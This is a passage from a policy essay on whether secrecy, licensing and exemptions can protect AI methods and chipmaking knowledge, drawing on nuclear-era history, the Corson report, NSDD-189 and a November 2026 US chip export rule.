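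These figures measure rediscovery and leaks together, and they are affected by chip supply as well. A lead of seven months fits a combined rate of about 1.7 a year, but security could help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how that rate divides:

| Assumption (illustrative) | *r* | *l* | Lead now | Lead if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rediscovery | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7 months | 8 months |
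| Mostly leaks | 0.3 | 1.4 | 7 months | 3 years 4 months |

Much of the disagreement about secrecy is about how China catches up. Mahmood thinks people should increasingly see Chinese successes as part of a state-backed campaign of theft. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that it is a mistake to base policy on theft alone, because Chinese researchers are innovative. The published evidence supports her point about innovation, since Chinese companies have described original techniques in enough detail for others to use them, but it can't show how much those companies also stole.

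*Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't involve stolen research. CNAS (2026) quotes an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House accuses foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models in "industrial-scale campaigns". A law that hid research papers would not prevent this, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers. Toner also thinks other factors matter at least as much.

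Defenders of secrecy can reply that a lead of a few months may be decisive if AI systems start to speed up AI research, since the leader would make more progress in that time. That is possible, but rivals would have such systems too and would use them to rediscover methods faster. A US law would also add little to the secrecy companies already practise, and DeepSeek could keep publishing.

### Why chip fabrication is different

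Chipmakers take much longer to catch up. TSMC began mass production of seven-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC had a comparable process working about three or four years later, using foreign machines. ASML built its first extreme-ultraviolet prototype in 2001, and chips made with the technology did not reach the market until 2019. No competitor has matched ASML's machines. China wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, according to Reuters, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

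This resembles the hard case, in which rivals rarely succeed alone and leaks matter a lot. Most of the leaks happen when employees change jobs. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC engineer, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC accused him of passing on its secrets, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint head of SMIC, which then moved from 28-nanometre chips to seven-nanometre ones in a few years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the same is true of AI, where confidentiality agreements can protect a document or a specific fact but not the general skill that researchers take to their next job.

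Catch-up times in fabrication also overstate the effect of secrecy, because they include the time needed to get machines, find suppliers and gain practice. The Soviet lag in chips had the same mix of causes. Where secrecy does help, it should probably be enforced through laws like those of Taiwan and South Korea, which punish theft and restrict some exports of technology. A ban on scientific papers would do less, since papers contain little of what a fab's engineers know.

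### Keeping methods from small groups

A second argument is that publication could give terrorists or criminals the method they need for an attack. This depends on assuming that a small group wants to do great harm, lacks a method rather than materials, and couldn't find the method by itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this argument as one reason to protect research insights, some of which could make dangerous AI capabilities easier to obtain.

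Secrecy is more likely to work against a small group than against China, because a small group has few good researchers and no spy service. But the group doesn't have to rediscover the method if somebody else publishes it. How long the method stays secret therefore depends on the least careful laboratory in the world working on the subject.

The assumption about materials also rules out many cases. A faster way to train large models is of little use to a group without thousands of chips. Nuclear weapons show how much materials can matter. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly despite secrecy, yet only nine countries have one. The argument for secrecy works best for a short recipe that needs only cheap equipment, such as a way to strip the safeguards from a model that can help design a pathogen. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining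 Frontier* opposes secrecy as a main strategy for regulating AI but says it might be necessary in some "extremely narrow and dangerous domains".

Computer security offers a partial counterexample. Its experts distrust systems that are safe only while attackers don't know how they work, and a good cipher stays secure even if everything but the key is public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this experience to AI and observes that the security industry has become more open without suffering much for it. Openness helps with weaknesses that a developer can repair, because outsiders help to find them, but there may be no repair for a published virus recipe. Open-weight models fall in between, because a developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

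### Protecting the limits on chips

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous AI development, and it lists security for algorithmic secrets as one of the means. If better methods spread, people not subject to the controls can do more with the chips they have, so a government that wants its chip limit to last has reason to keep those methods secret.

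The reasoning is sound, but the effect may be small. On the trend that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year. Someone who learns each improvement 0.4 years late needs about 1.6 times as many chips as the leader for the same result:

*3^0.4 ≈ 1.6*

In the model's easy case, stopping every leak lengthens the delay to 0.5 years and raises the multiple to 1.7. Either way, the number of chips an outsider needs falls at the same rate, only a few months later, so a chip limit that would have become useless in three years lasts three and a half.

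Chip controls may even shorten the delay, because a company with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer. Secrecy also does not restrain whoever holds the secret, so the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes further than secrecy.

Secrecy fits this purpose better for methods of making chips, because rediscovery in this field is slow enough for security to gain several years.

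### Buying time for safety

A leader that is far ahead has time to slow down and test its systems. Aschenbrenner gives this as a further reason to protect the American lead. The argument holds only if the lead is long enough to be useful, the leader uses it for safety, and the necessary research can wait until the leader slows down.

Ord disputes the first and last of these. If rivals learn the key ideas within two months to two years, a developer that leaves safety until just before it builds general AI will have almost no time for it. He concludes that safety research must happen alongside the rest of the research. Barnett and Scher think the field might need decades to become confident that such systems are safe, so even the ten-year lead in the hard case might be too short.

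The second assumption may fail if officials fear a rival and cannot see how far behind it is, because they may prefer to extend their lead rather than use it to make time for safety work. The argument also doesn't support hiding safety research, since a rival that unknowingly builds a dangerous system can harm everyone. A government that wanted time for safety would have reason to publish tests and methods of control while keeping secret the ways to make models more powerful. Researchers can't always separate the two, because techniques that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful.

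### Hidden mistakes and slower work

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control after 1945, and found secrecy harmful in several ways. The clearest case is the forecast of how long the American monopoly would last. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, largely because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had estimated three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. But Groves had won the argument, partly because he could tell opponents that they hadn't seen the evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe trace President Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

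Secrecy also hampered military planners. A January 1946 plan named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. By the end of that year the United States had around seven. The planners didn't know this, and none of the bases they meant to use had the equipment to load atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, formally complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

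Secrecy also slows the country that imposes it. In a September 1945 letter, which Grace quotes in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Bush told Truman that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. American scientists had missed the idea of a fast-neutron bomb for two years, and the official who did not pass on Britain's wartime findings kept them from learning about it until a physicist flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied.

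Even small drawbacks can cancel the benefit of secrecy. In the easy case, perfect security adds about five weeks to a lead. If the rules slow the leader's own work by 10%, the leader loses five weeks every year.

*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* describes a 1989 essay in which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz claimed that open societies develop better technology than secretive ones over the long run, so they should resist secrecy even when it looks useful in the short term. American analysts blamed the Soviet chip industry's troubles partly on excessive secrecy, which fits his claim. But the industry had many other faults, and the very secretive Manhattan Project succeeded. Kantrowitz's claim is plausible for a whole economy over decades, though it is a much weaker guide to whether a government should publish a particular result.

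### Public debate and distrust between states

In 1941 President Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because much of the best early thinking about atomic weapons came from scientists. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, even Truman and most of his top advisers did not know the size of the stockpile as it grew, and they considered few ideas for arms control.

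In autumn 1945 Groves shocked a hearing by remarking that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. The public had to guess, and by October 1947 about 60% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public was about as wrong about Soviet progress as Groves was, in the opposite direction. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, discussing Wellerstein's history of the subject, concludes that secrecy did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but did stifle debate about them.

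Wellerstein told Grace that the scientists who began nuclear secrecy, and even the military planners, had expected most of it to end soon after the war. A government that makes AI research secret for a few years should expect trouble ending the secrecy, because the officials who control secret information gain power from it. Groves, for example, used his control to discredit Bohr, Szilard, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal as careless or disloyal.

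Secrecy can also make rivals trust each other less. In 1944 Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Churchill refused. Ord notes that the West had little to lose, since Soviet spies had already reported the project, though he is unsure that the offer would have prevented the Cold War. By early 1945 the spies had also learned that the United States and Britain were secretly buying up the world's uranium. So secrecy failed to hide the project from Stalin, and the secret purchases showed him that his allies were working against him. Zaidi and Dafoe claim only that the secrecy *may* have added to the distrust. Stalin had plenty of other reasons for suspicion. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that secret diplomacy sometimes helps, as it did before Nixon's visit to China.

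The same problem arises in the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues for great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Barnett and Scher observe that the plan needs security good enough to keep AI away from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. Under perfect secrecy, a government couldn't tell whether its rival was three years or three months from a breakthrough. It might well assume three months and attack its rival's data centres while it still could.

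## Who should be exempt?

Secrecy and licensing do less damage if the people who most need access can have it. An exemption may let a physicist publish, an ally buy chips or a judge read secret evidence when the rules would stop most other people. An adversary could also exploit any exemption, so lawmakers have usually attached conditions.

### Basic researchers

In 1946 Congress gave up trying to exempt basic nuclear science because, as Quist reports, it came to see atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science as largely inseparable. After the disputes over chip conferences, a National Academies panel tried again in 1982 to draw a line between science and technology. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel.

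The Corson report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open publication. It recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead of the Soviet Union instead of hiding results from it. Most university research would be completely open and a little would be classified. In a small grey area between the two, the government could impose limits only if a technology met all four of these criteria:

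1. It is developing rapidly, and new science soon finds a practical use.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even in the grey area the limits were mild. The government could keep scientists from certain countries off a project it paid for. It could also ask authors to send it a copy of their manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. It then had 60 days to suggest changes, which the authors could refuse.

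If China is substituted for the Soviet Union, the criteria apply differently to AI methods and chipmaking. AI methods easily meet the first criterion, and some meet the second and third. Most fail the fourth, because Chinese laboratories discover and publish methods of their own. The production knowledge at ASML and TSMC could meet all four, since only a few friendly countries have it.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, dropped the grey area. It covers *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and says these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wants to keep university research it funds secret must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive allows no other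 limits unless a statute provides for them. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks.

Export law has a matching rule, the fundamental research exclusion. A result is generally free of BIS's controls if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. This applies to companies as well as universities. The exclusion covers a project's results, but not all the information used to produce them. A professor can publish a new circuit design without a licence, but may need one to show a foreign student a manufacturer's confidential process manual.

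People can abuse the exclusion by treating weapons work as ordinary academic research. John Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on plasma devices for military drones under an Air Force contract and gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to the work. A jury convicted him in 2008 of breaking the export rules for weapons, and he received a four-year prison sentence. One safeguard is that the exclusion depends partly on what researchers have agreed to, which a court can read in a contract.

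Recent pressure on open research has come mainly from Congress. In September 2025 the House committee on competition with China reported that Pentagon-funded researchers had published more than 1,400 papers with Chinese partners in about two years, many of them with institutions linked to China's military. A bill called the SAFE Research Act would have denied federal grants to scientists with such ties. The House added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. The number of joint papers is weak evidence of harm, because it doesn't show how much the Chinese partners learned beyond what the papers made public.

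Fischer and colleagues think the government could require review of federally funded AI papers before publication without violating NSDD-189. But they expect the obstacles to be at least as great as for a voluntary scheme, which they think few researchers would join unless the danger became much more immediate. They also doubt reviewers could keep up with a field this large, except in very specific subfields. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography handled fewer than 100 papers a year.

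### Allies

British scientists had helped to start the American bomb project and later worked at Los Alamos. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. Few Americans knew of the agreement, and the American copy was misfiled among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Congress therefore wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without considering it. The Act stopped exchanges of atomic information with every foreign country, including Britain. Its sponsor, Senator McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would have written it differently if he had known of the agreement.

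The cut-off didn't prevent Britain from getting the bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own and tested one in October 1952. It had to repeat work that Americans had already done, at a time when both countries expected to fight on the same side. A small exchange of information resumed in 1948, but talks on a broader exchange collapsed in 1950 after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs. He had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, and the Americans had relied on Britain's security checks. Exempting an ally thus means relying on how well it vets its own people.

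Congress reopened full cooperation in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. The new law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" towards its own atomic weapons. The president also had to find that the exchange would not create an unreasonable risk, and Congress had time to reject the agreement. Britain and the United States signed their agreement the day after the law took effect, and that agreement is still in force.

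The condition meant that Americans would not create a new nuclear power by sharing designs. But it also rewarded allies for building a bomb against American wishes. By the time Britain qualified, it needed the help less, and the United States had lost most of what it might have gained by keeping British research under joint control.

The November 2026 chip rule also uses lists to distinguish between allies. Some chip designers avoid the rule's worldwide licence requirement because BIS approves them individually. The other way to avoid it is to be "authorized", which a designer can be only if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on one of two BIS lists of partners, as Holland & Knight explain. Israel is on neither list. National Law Review advises factories to check both a designer's location and its ultimate parent, because some of the rule's tests apply to each separately. Without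 the check on the parent, a Chinese company could get around the rule by opening a design office in a friendly country.

This exemption is partly temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved both the date that governs authorized status and the application deadline from April to 31 December 2026.

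The main objection to a country list is that a company's location is a poor guide to how careful it is. A careless designer in a listed country gets easier treatment than a careful one in Israel. For the United Arab Emirates, the rule instead exempts transactions in which the US government has approved every party in advance. This matches the risk more closely, but it takes officials more time and gives companies a reason to lobby them.

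### Companies

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors, but they needed classified data to design them. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing *access permits*. A company had to show that it could use the information in its business, and each employee who would see it needed a security clearance. Confidential data required a simpler background check than Secret data. The permits were for civilian work and did not give access to weapons design data.

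Permits gave their holders an advantage over companies without them. They also gave the government leverage over the holders, as the four centrifuge developers found when the AEC asked them to stop work in the 1960s. Because companies wanted to keep their access, they protected the secrets, but they were also in a weak position to resist an unreasonable request.

A similar scheme for AI would work differently because AI companies discover most of their methods themselves, whereas in 1955 the government had the secrets and companies wanted to see them. An AI permit would often allow a company to use or share its own ideas. Large companies could afford the clearances and lawyers, so the scheme would probably strengthen the few that already lead.

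The November rule exempts American companies, on the basis of nationality, from needing a licence to receive chips in Malaysia and the four other countries it singles out for diversion risk. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these companies file monthly reports, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) places the duty on the exporter, who must report by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

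There is a reasonable case for exempting American companies, because BIS can question an American parent company, fine it or refer it to prosecutors much more easily than a foreign one. But American ownership doesn't guarantee good conduct, as the charges against a co-founder of Supermicro suggest. A report filed at delivery also can't include customers who arrive later. The rule limits this second risk because, as WilmerHale point out, its remote-access control has no exception for data centres run by American companies. An American operator in Malaysia can import chips without a licence but still needs one before it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

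Competitors in Southeast Asia could object that the exemption is partly a commercial favour. A Malaysian operator must wait for a licence while an American company nearby imports the same chips freely. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that computing power built for Chinese customers may now pass to American ones. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is TikTok's parent, ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Mint also reports industry fears that some small operators with only Chinese customers will smuggle their chips into China instead.

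### Recommendation systems

The November rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system". This is software "exclusively designed and exclusively used" by a shop or social network to rank, filter or suggest products and content. According to Katten, any system that generates text, images, software or other new content is ineligible. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made.

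BIS reasons that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models, and a US official told Mint that the aim was to avoid harming legitimate business. The exemption could matter a great deal because rented foreign chips supply about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited by Mint.

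The word "exclusively" will be hard to enforce. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the biggest Chinese customers in Malaysia, both run recommendation systems and build advanced AI models, and the same chips can do either job. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the amount of computing power, so even a small share of a large site could be significant. If a centre used 100,000 H100s for recommendations and secretly moved 1% of them to other work, those 1,000 chips would exceed the licensing threshold for that work, which is about 758.

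BIS's own explanation of the rule seems to contradict the exemption. According to Katten, the explanation says operators serving recommendation systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, so the firm advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. BIS's reasoning also fits poorly with US policy on TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because members feared that China could manipulate what the app's recommendation system showed people.

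### Overseers, inspectors and whistleblowers

Someone outside an agency has to see its secrets for its mistakes to be found. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each house could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Committee members did not need clearances, but their staff did.

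In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler took an overnight train to Washington with part of a secret history of the hydrogen bomb, compiled by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He lost it, and investigators never found it. Later that year William Borden, who had recently left his post as the committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954. The committee became a strong promoter of nuclear power, so it was a poor judge of complaints about the industry's safety. Congress abolished it in 1977.

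Federal judges may read secret evidence because of their office, but lawyers need clearances. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers saw secret filings they couldn't discuss with their clients. A 1980 law lets judges in criminal trials replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still get a fair trial.

A judge who hears only from the government may also be misinformed. In 2011 Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some US spying in secret, complained that the government had, for the third time in less than three years, admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on a group of outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government. A court that reviewed secret AI research would need similar lawyers and independent technical experts.

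Inspectors need enough access to tell a real site from a staged one. In the Supermicro case, according to Mint, an American officer at a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025 saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. BIS had eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. It could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

International inspectors can also be spies. In the 1990s American intelligence used United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials, and press reports of this in 1999 strengthened Iraq's case for keeping inspectors out. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this danger through *managed access*, which lets the host country cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

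Whistleblowers are useful because inspectors can't be everywhere. Scher and colleagues rely on them to find hidden chips and expose forbidden research. Since 1978, Congress has protected employees in the civilian nuclear industry who report safety problems. There is no equivalent federal law specifically for AI employees. A 2016 law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal.

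California has gone further since January 2026, protecting certain employees of large AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. This mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an ordinary engineer may not be protected. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it.

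None of these laws was written for a system in which the research itself is secret. An employee who gave a secret file to a newspaper could do real damage, but so could a rule that left honest employees with nobody to report concerns to. The usual answer is to name cleared recipients for those concerns, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. At least one of them should be independent of the agency that imposed the secrecy.

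### Safety researchers

Some safety knowledge is worth sharing with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone without a code from setting off the weapons. American officials described the idea publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it, since Americans would also be safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't use a nuclear weapon.

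Sharing the details was harder. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but had not supplied the locks. American law restricted sharing weapon technology, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

In AI, publishing an idea can be enough to spread a capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The method served a safety aim by making models better at doing what users wanted, and also helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

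Other safety work, such as accident reports, tests for deception and methods of monitoring models, can help other developers without making their models much more powerful. Tests for dangerous knowledge need more care, because the questions themselves can reveal dangerous information. A 2024 set of 3,668 questions on biological, chemical and computer weapons was stripped of sensitive material before publication. It tests related knowledge instead, on the assumption that a model without that knowledge would also lack the dangerous details.

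A general exemption for "safety research" would encourage developers to relabel other research as safety work. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* found that models' scores on many safety tests rose with their general ability, so a developer could report safety progress just by building a stronger model. A narrower exemption for tests, incident reports and monitoring methods would be easier to apply. Reviewers could then judge papers on training methods case by case, though they would sometimes make mistakes.

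Limits on computing power can also stop safety research. Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligent AI until researchers know how to make it safe, so their plan depends on such research continuing. But they expect much harder safety problems to appear only in more capable systems, which their treaty would ban, so researchers would have to work with existing models, small new ones and theory. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think people could not recover from a failure in a much more capable system.

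### Military and intelligence data centres

Governments rarely let foreign inspectors into military computer rooms, where they might learn about war plans, intelligence sources or weak points. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks of verification. Their draft treaty therefore allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence sites. The United States and China would probably not sign without a concession of this kind.

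The concession applies to the place where a government would most like to hide a forbidden project. A military site with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of full sixteen-bit speed, could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit, in about three days:

*10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 250,000 seconds*

Inspectors who visited every few months would miss it. Knowing this, each side might assume the other was cheating and start its own secret project.

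Nuclear inspection has a similar gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so a country without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of normal international inspection to fuel a submarine. Some submarines use uranium enriched enough for a bomb. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear submarines under its 2021 agreement with Britain and the United States, would be the first to use this exemption. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, and it will receive the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling. These conditions make misuse slower and easier to notice, though inspectors cannot look inside a submarine at sea.

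AI treaty negotiators could copy the idea of a sealed unit. They could let inspectors count the chips at a military site, measure its power use from outside and limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs slow. Inspectors would not need to read any data, but they would have to trust equipment inside a building the host controls, and the host could ask for exceptions whenever its military needed more computing power. A low cap on the number of chips in lightly inspected sites would be a stronger protection, because it would limit the damage if the other measures failed.

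### Applied research and small users

Scher and colleagues describe their research limits as narrow, and their draft treaty exempts applied work such as medical diagnosis. But they add that the restrictions might later expand, so a hospital could not be sure that its project would stay permitted.

Applied work can also produce a general method. A team that wanted a better model of proteins might find a cheaper way to train every kind of model. They would have broken no rule when they started, but they would need somewhere to report the result and a quick answer on whether they could publish. If reporting meant losing years of work, they would have a reason not to report the result.

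The treaty's two exemptions for small users, 16 H100s outside monitored sites and training runs below 10^22 operations, fit together fairly well. At the speed used earlier, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations:

*10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15 a second) ≈ 1.6 million seconds*

Training runs below 10^22 operations would be exempt. That limit is about a thirtieth of the computation OpenAI used to train its 2020 model GPT-3, and it is enough for most university teaching and many research projects. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

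People can get round a quantity limit by making several small purchases. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, set up a sham company and within 28 days obtained a licence for a small quantity of radioactive material. They altered the licence to remove the limit, and two suppliers who didn't notice the change agreed to sell them 45 measuring instruments, which together contained enough material for a small "dirty bomb". The regulator then tightened its checks on new applicants. Sellers of AI chips would need a shared record of purchases, because otherwise one person could buy 16 chips from each of ten shops without any shop knowing the total.

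Because the November rule counts linked data centres together, Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest. A company could do this to comply with the rule or to stay just under the threshold, and BIS would find it hard to tell from outside which motive it had.

### Three ways to draw the line

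Exemptions can depend on who someone is, what work they do or how much hardware they use.

| Basis | Examples | What officials check | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Allies, permit holders, US-headquartered companies | Nationality, ownership, clearances | Front companies, spies, later changes of customer |
| What | Fundamental research, recommendation systems, safety tests | Contracts, publications, how chips are used | False labels, mixed use |
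| How much | 16 chips, 12 million TPP | Chip counts, sales records, power use | Splitting, more efficient methods |

Identity is the easiest test to apply because officials can check it before anything happens. It suits people who must see a secret to do their jobs, such as judges, inspectors and reactor engineers. It is less useful for predicting what people will do afterwards, since Klaus Fuchs had a clearance when he passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and an American company can have a dishonest manager. It also offends those left out, and Britain responded to its exclusion from American nuclear research by building its own bomb.

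Basing exemptions on the work being done comes closest to targeting the actual danger, but how well this works depends on whether outsiders can see the work. A scientist who claims the fundamental research exclusion is promising to publish, and anyone can later check whether she did, so her claim needs little policing. A company that claims to run only a recommendation system does so on chips in a locked building, so checking its claim takes inspectors or reliable monitoring equipment.

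Exempting people who deal in small quantities spares most people any contact with the system and doesn't require officials to judge motives. This works for chips but hardly at all for ideas, because a short description of a method can be as dangerous as a long one. Officials would also need to lower the limits as training methods improve, and each time some people would need permission for the first time.

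A combination of tests would probably work better than any single one. Small users could be exempt based on quantity alone. Larger users could claim an exemption for their kind of work if they accepted checks on how they used the chips. Identity would matter mainly for access to secrets. Under this approach, BIS would keep the exemption for recommendation systems but cap the computing power a company could get on its word alone. Above the cap, the data centre would have to let someone verify what its chips were doing.
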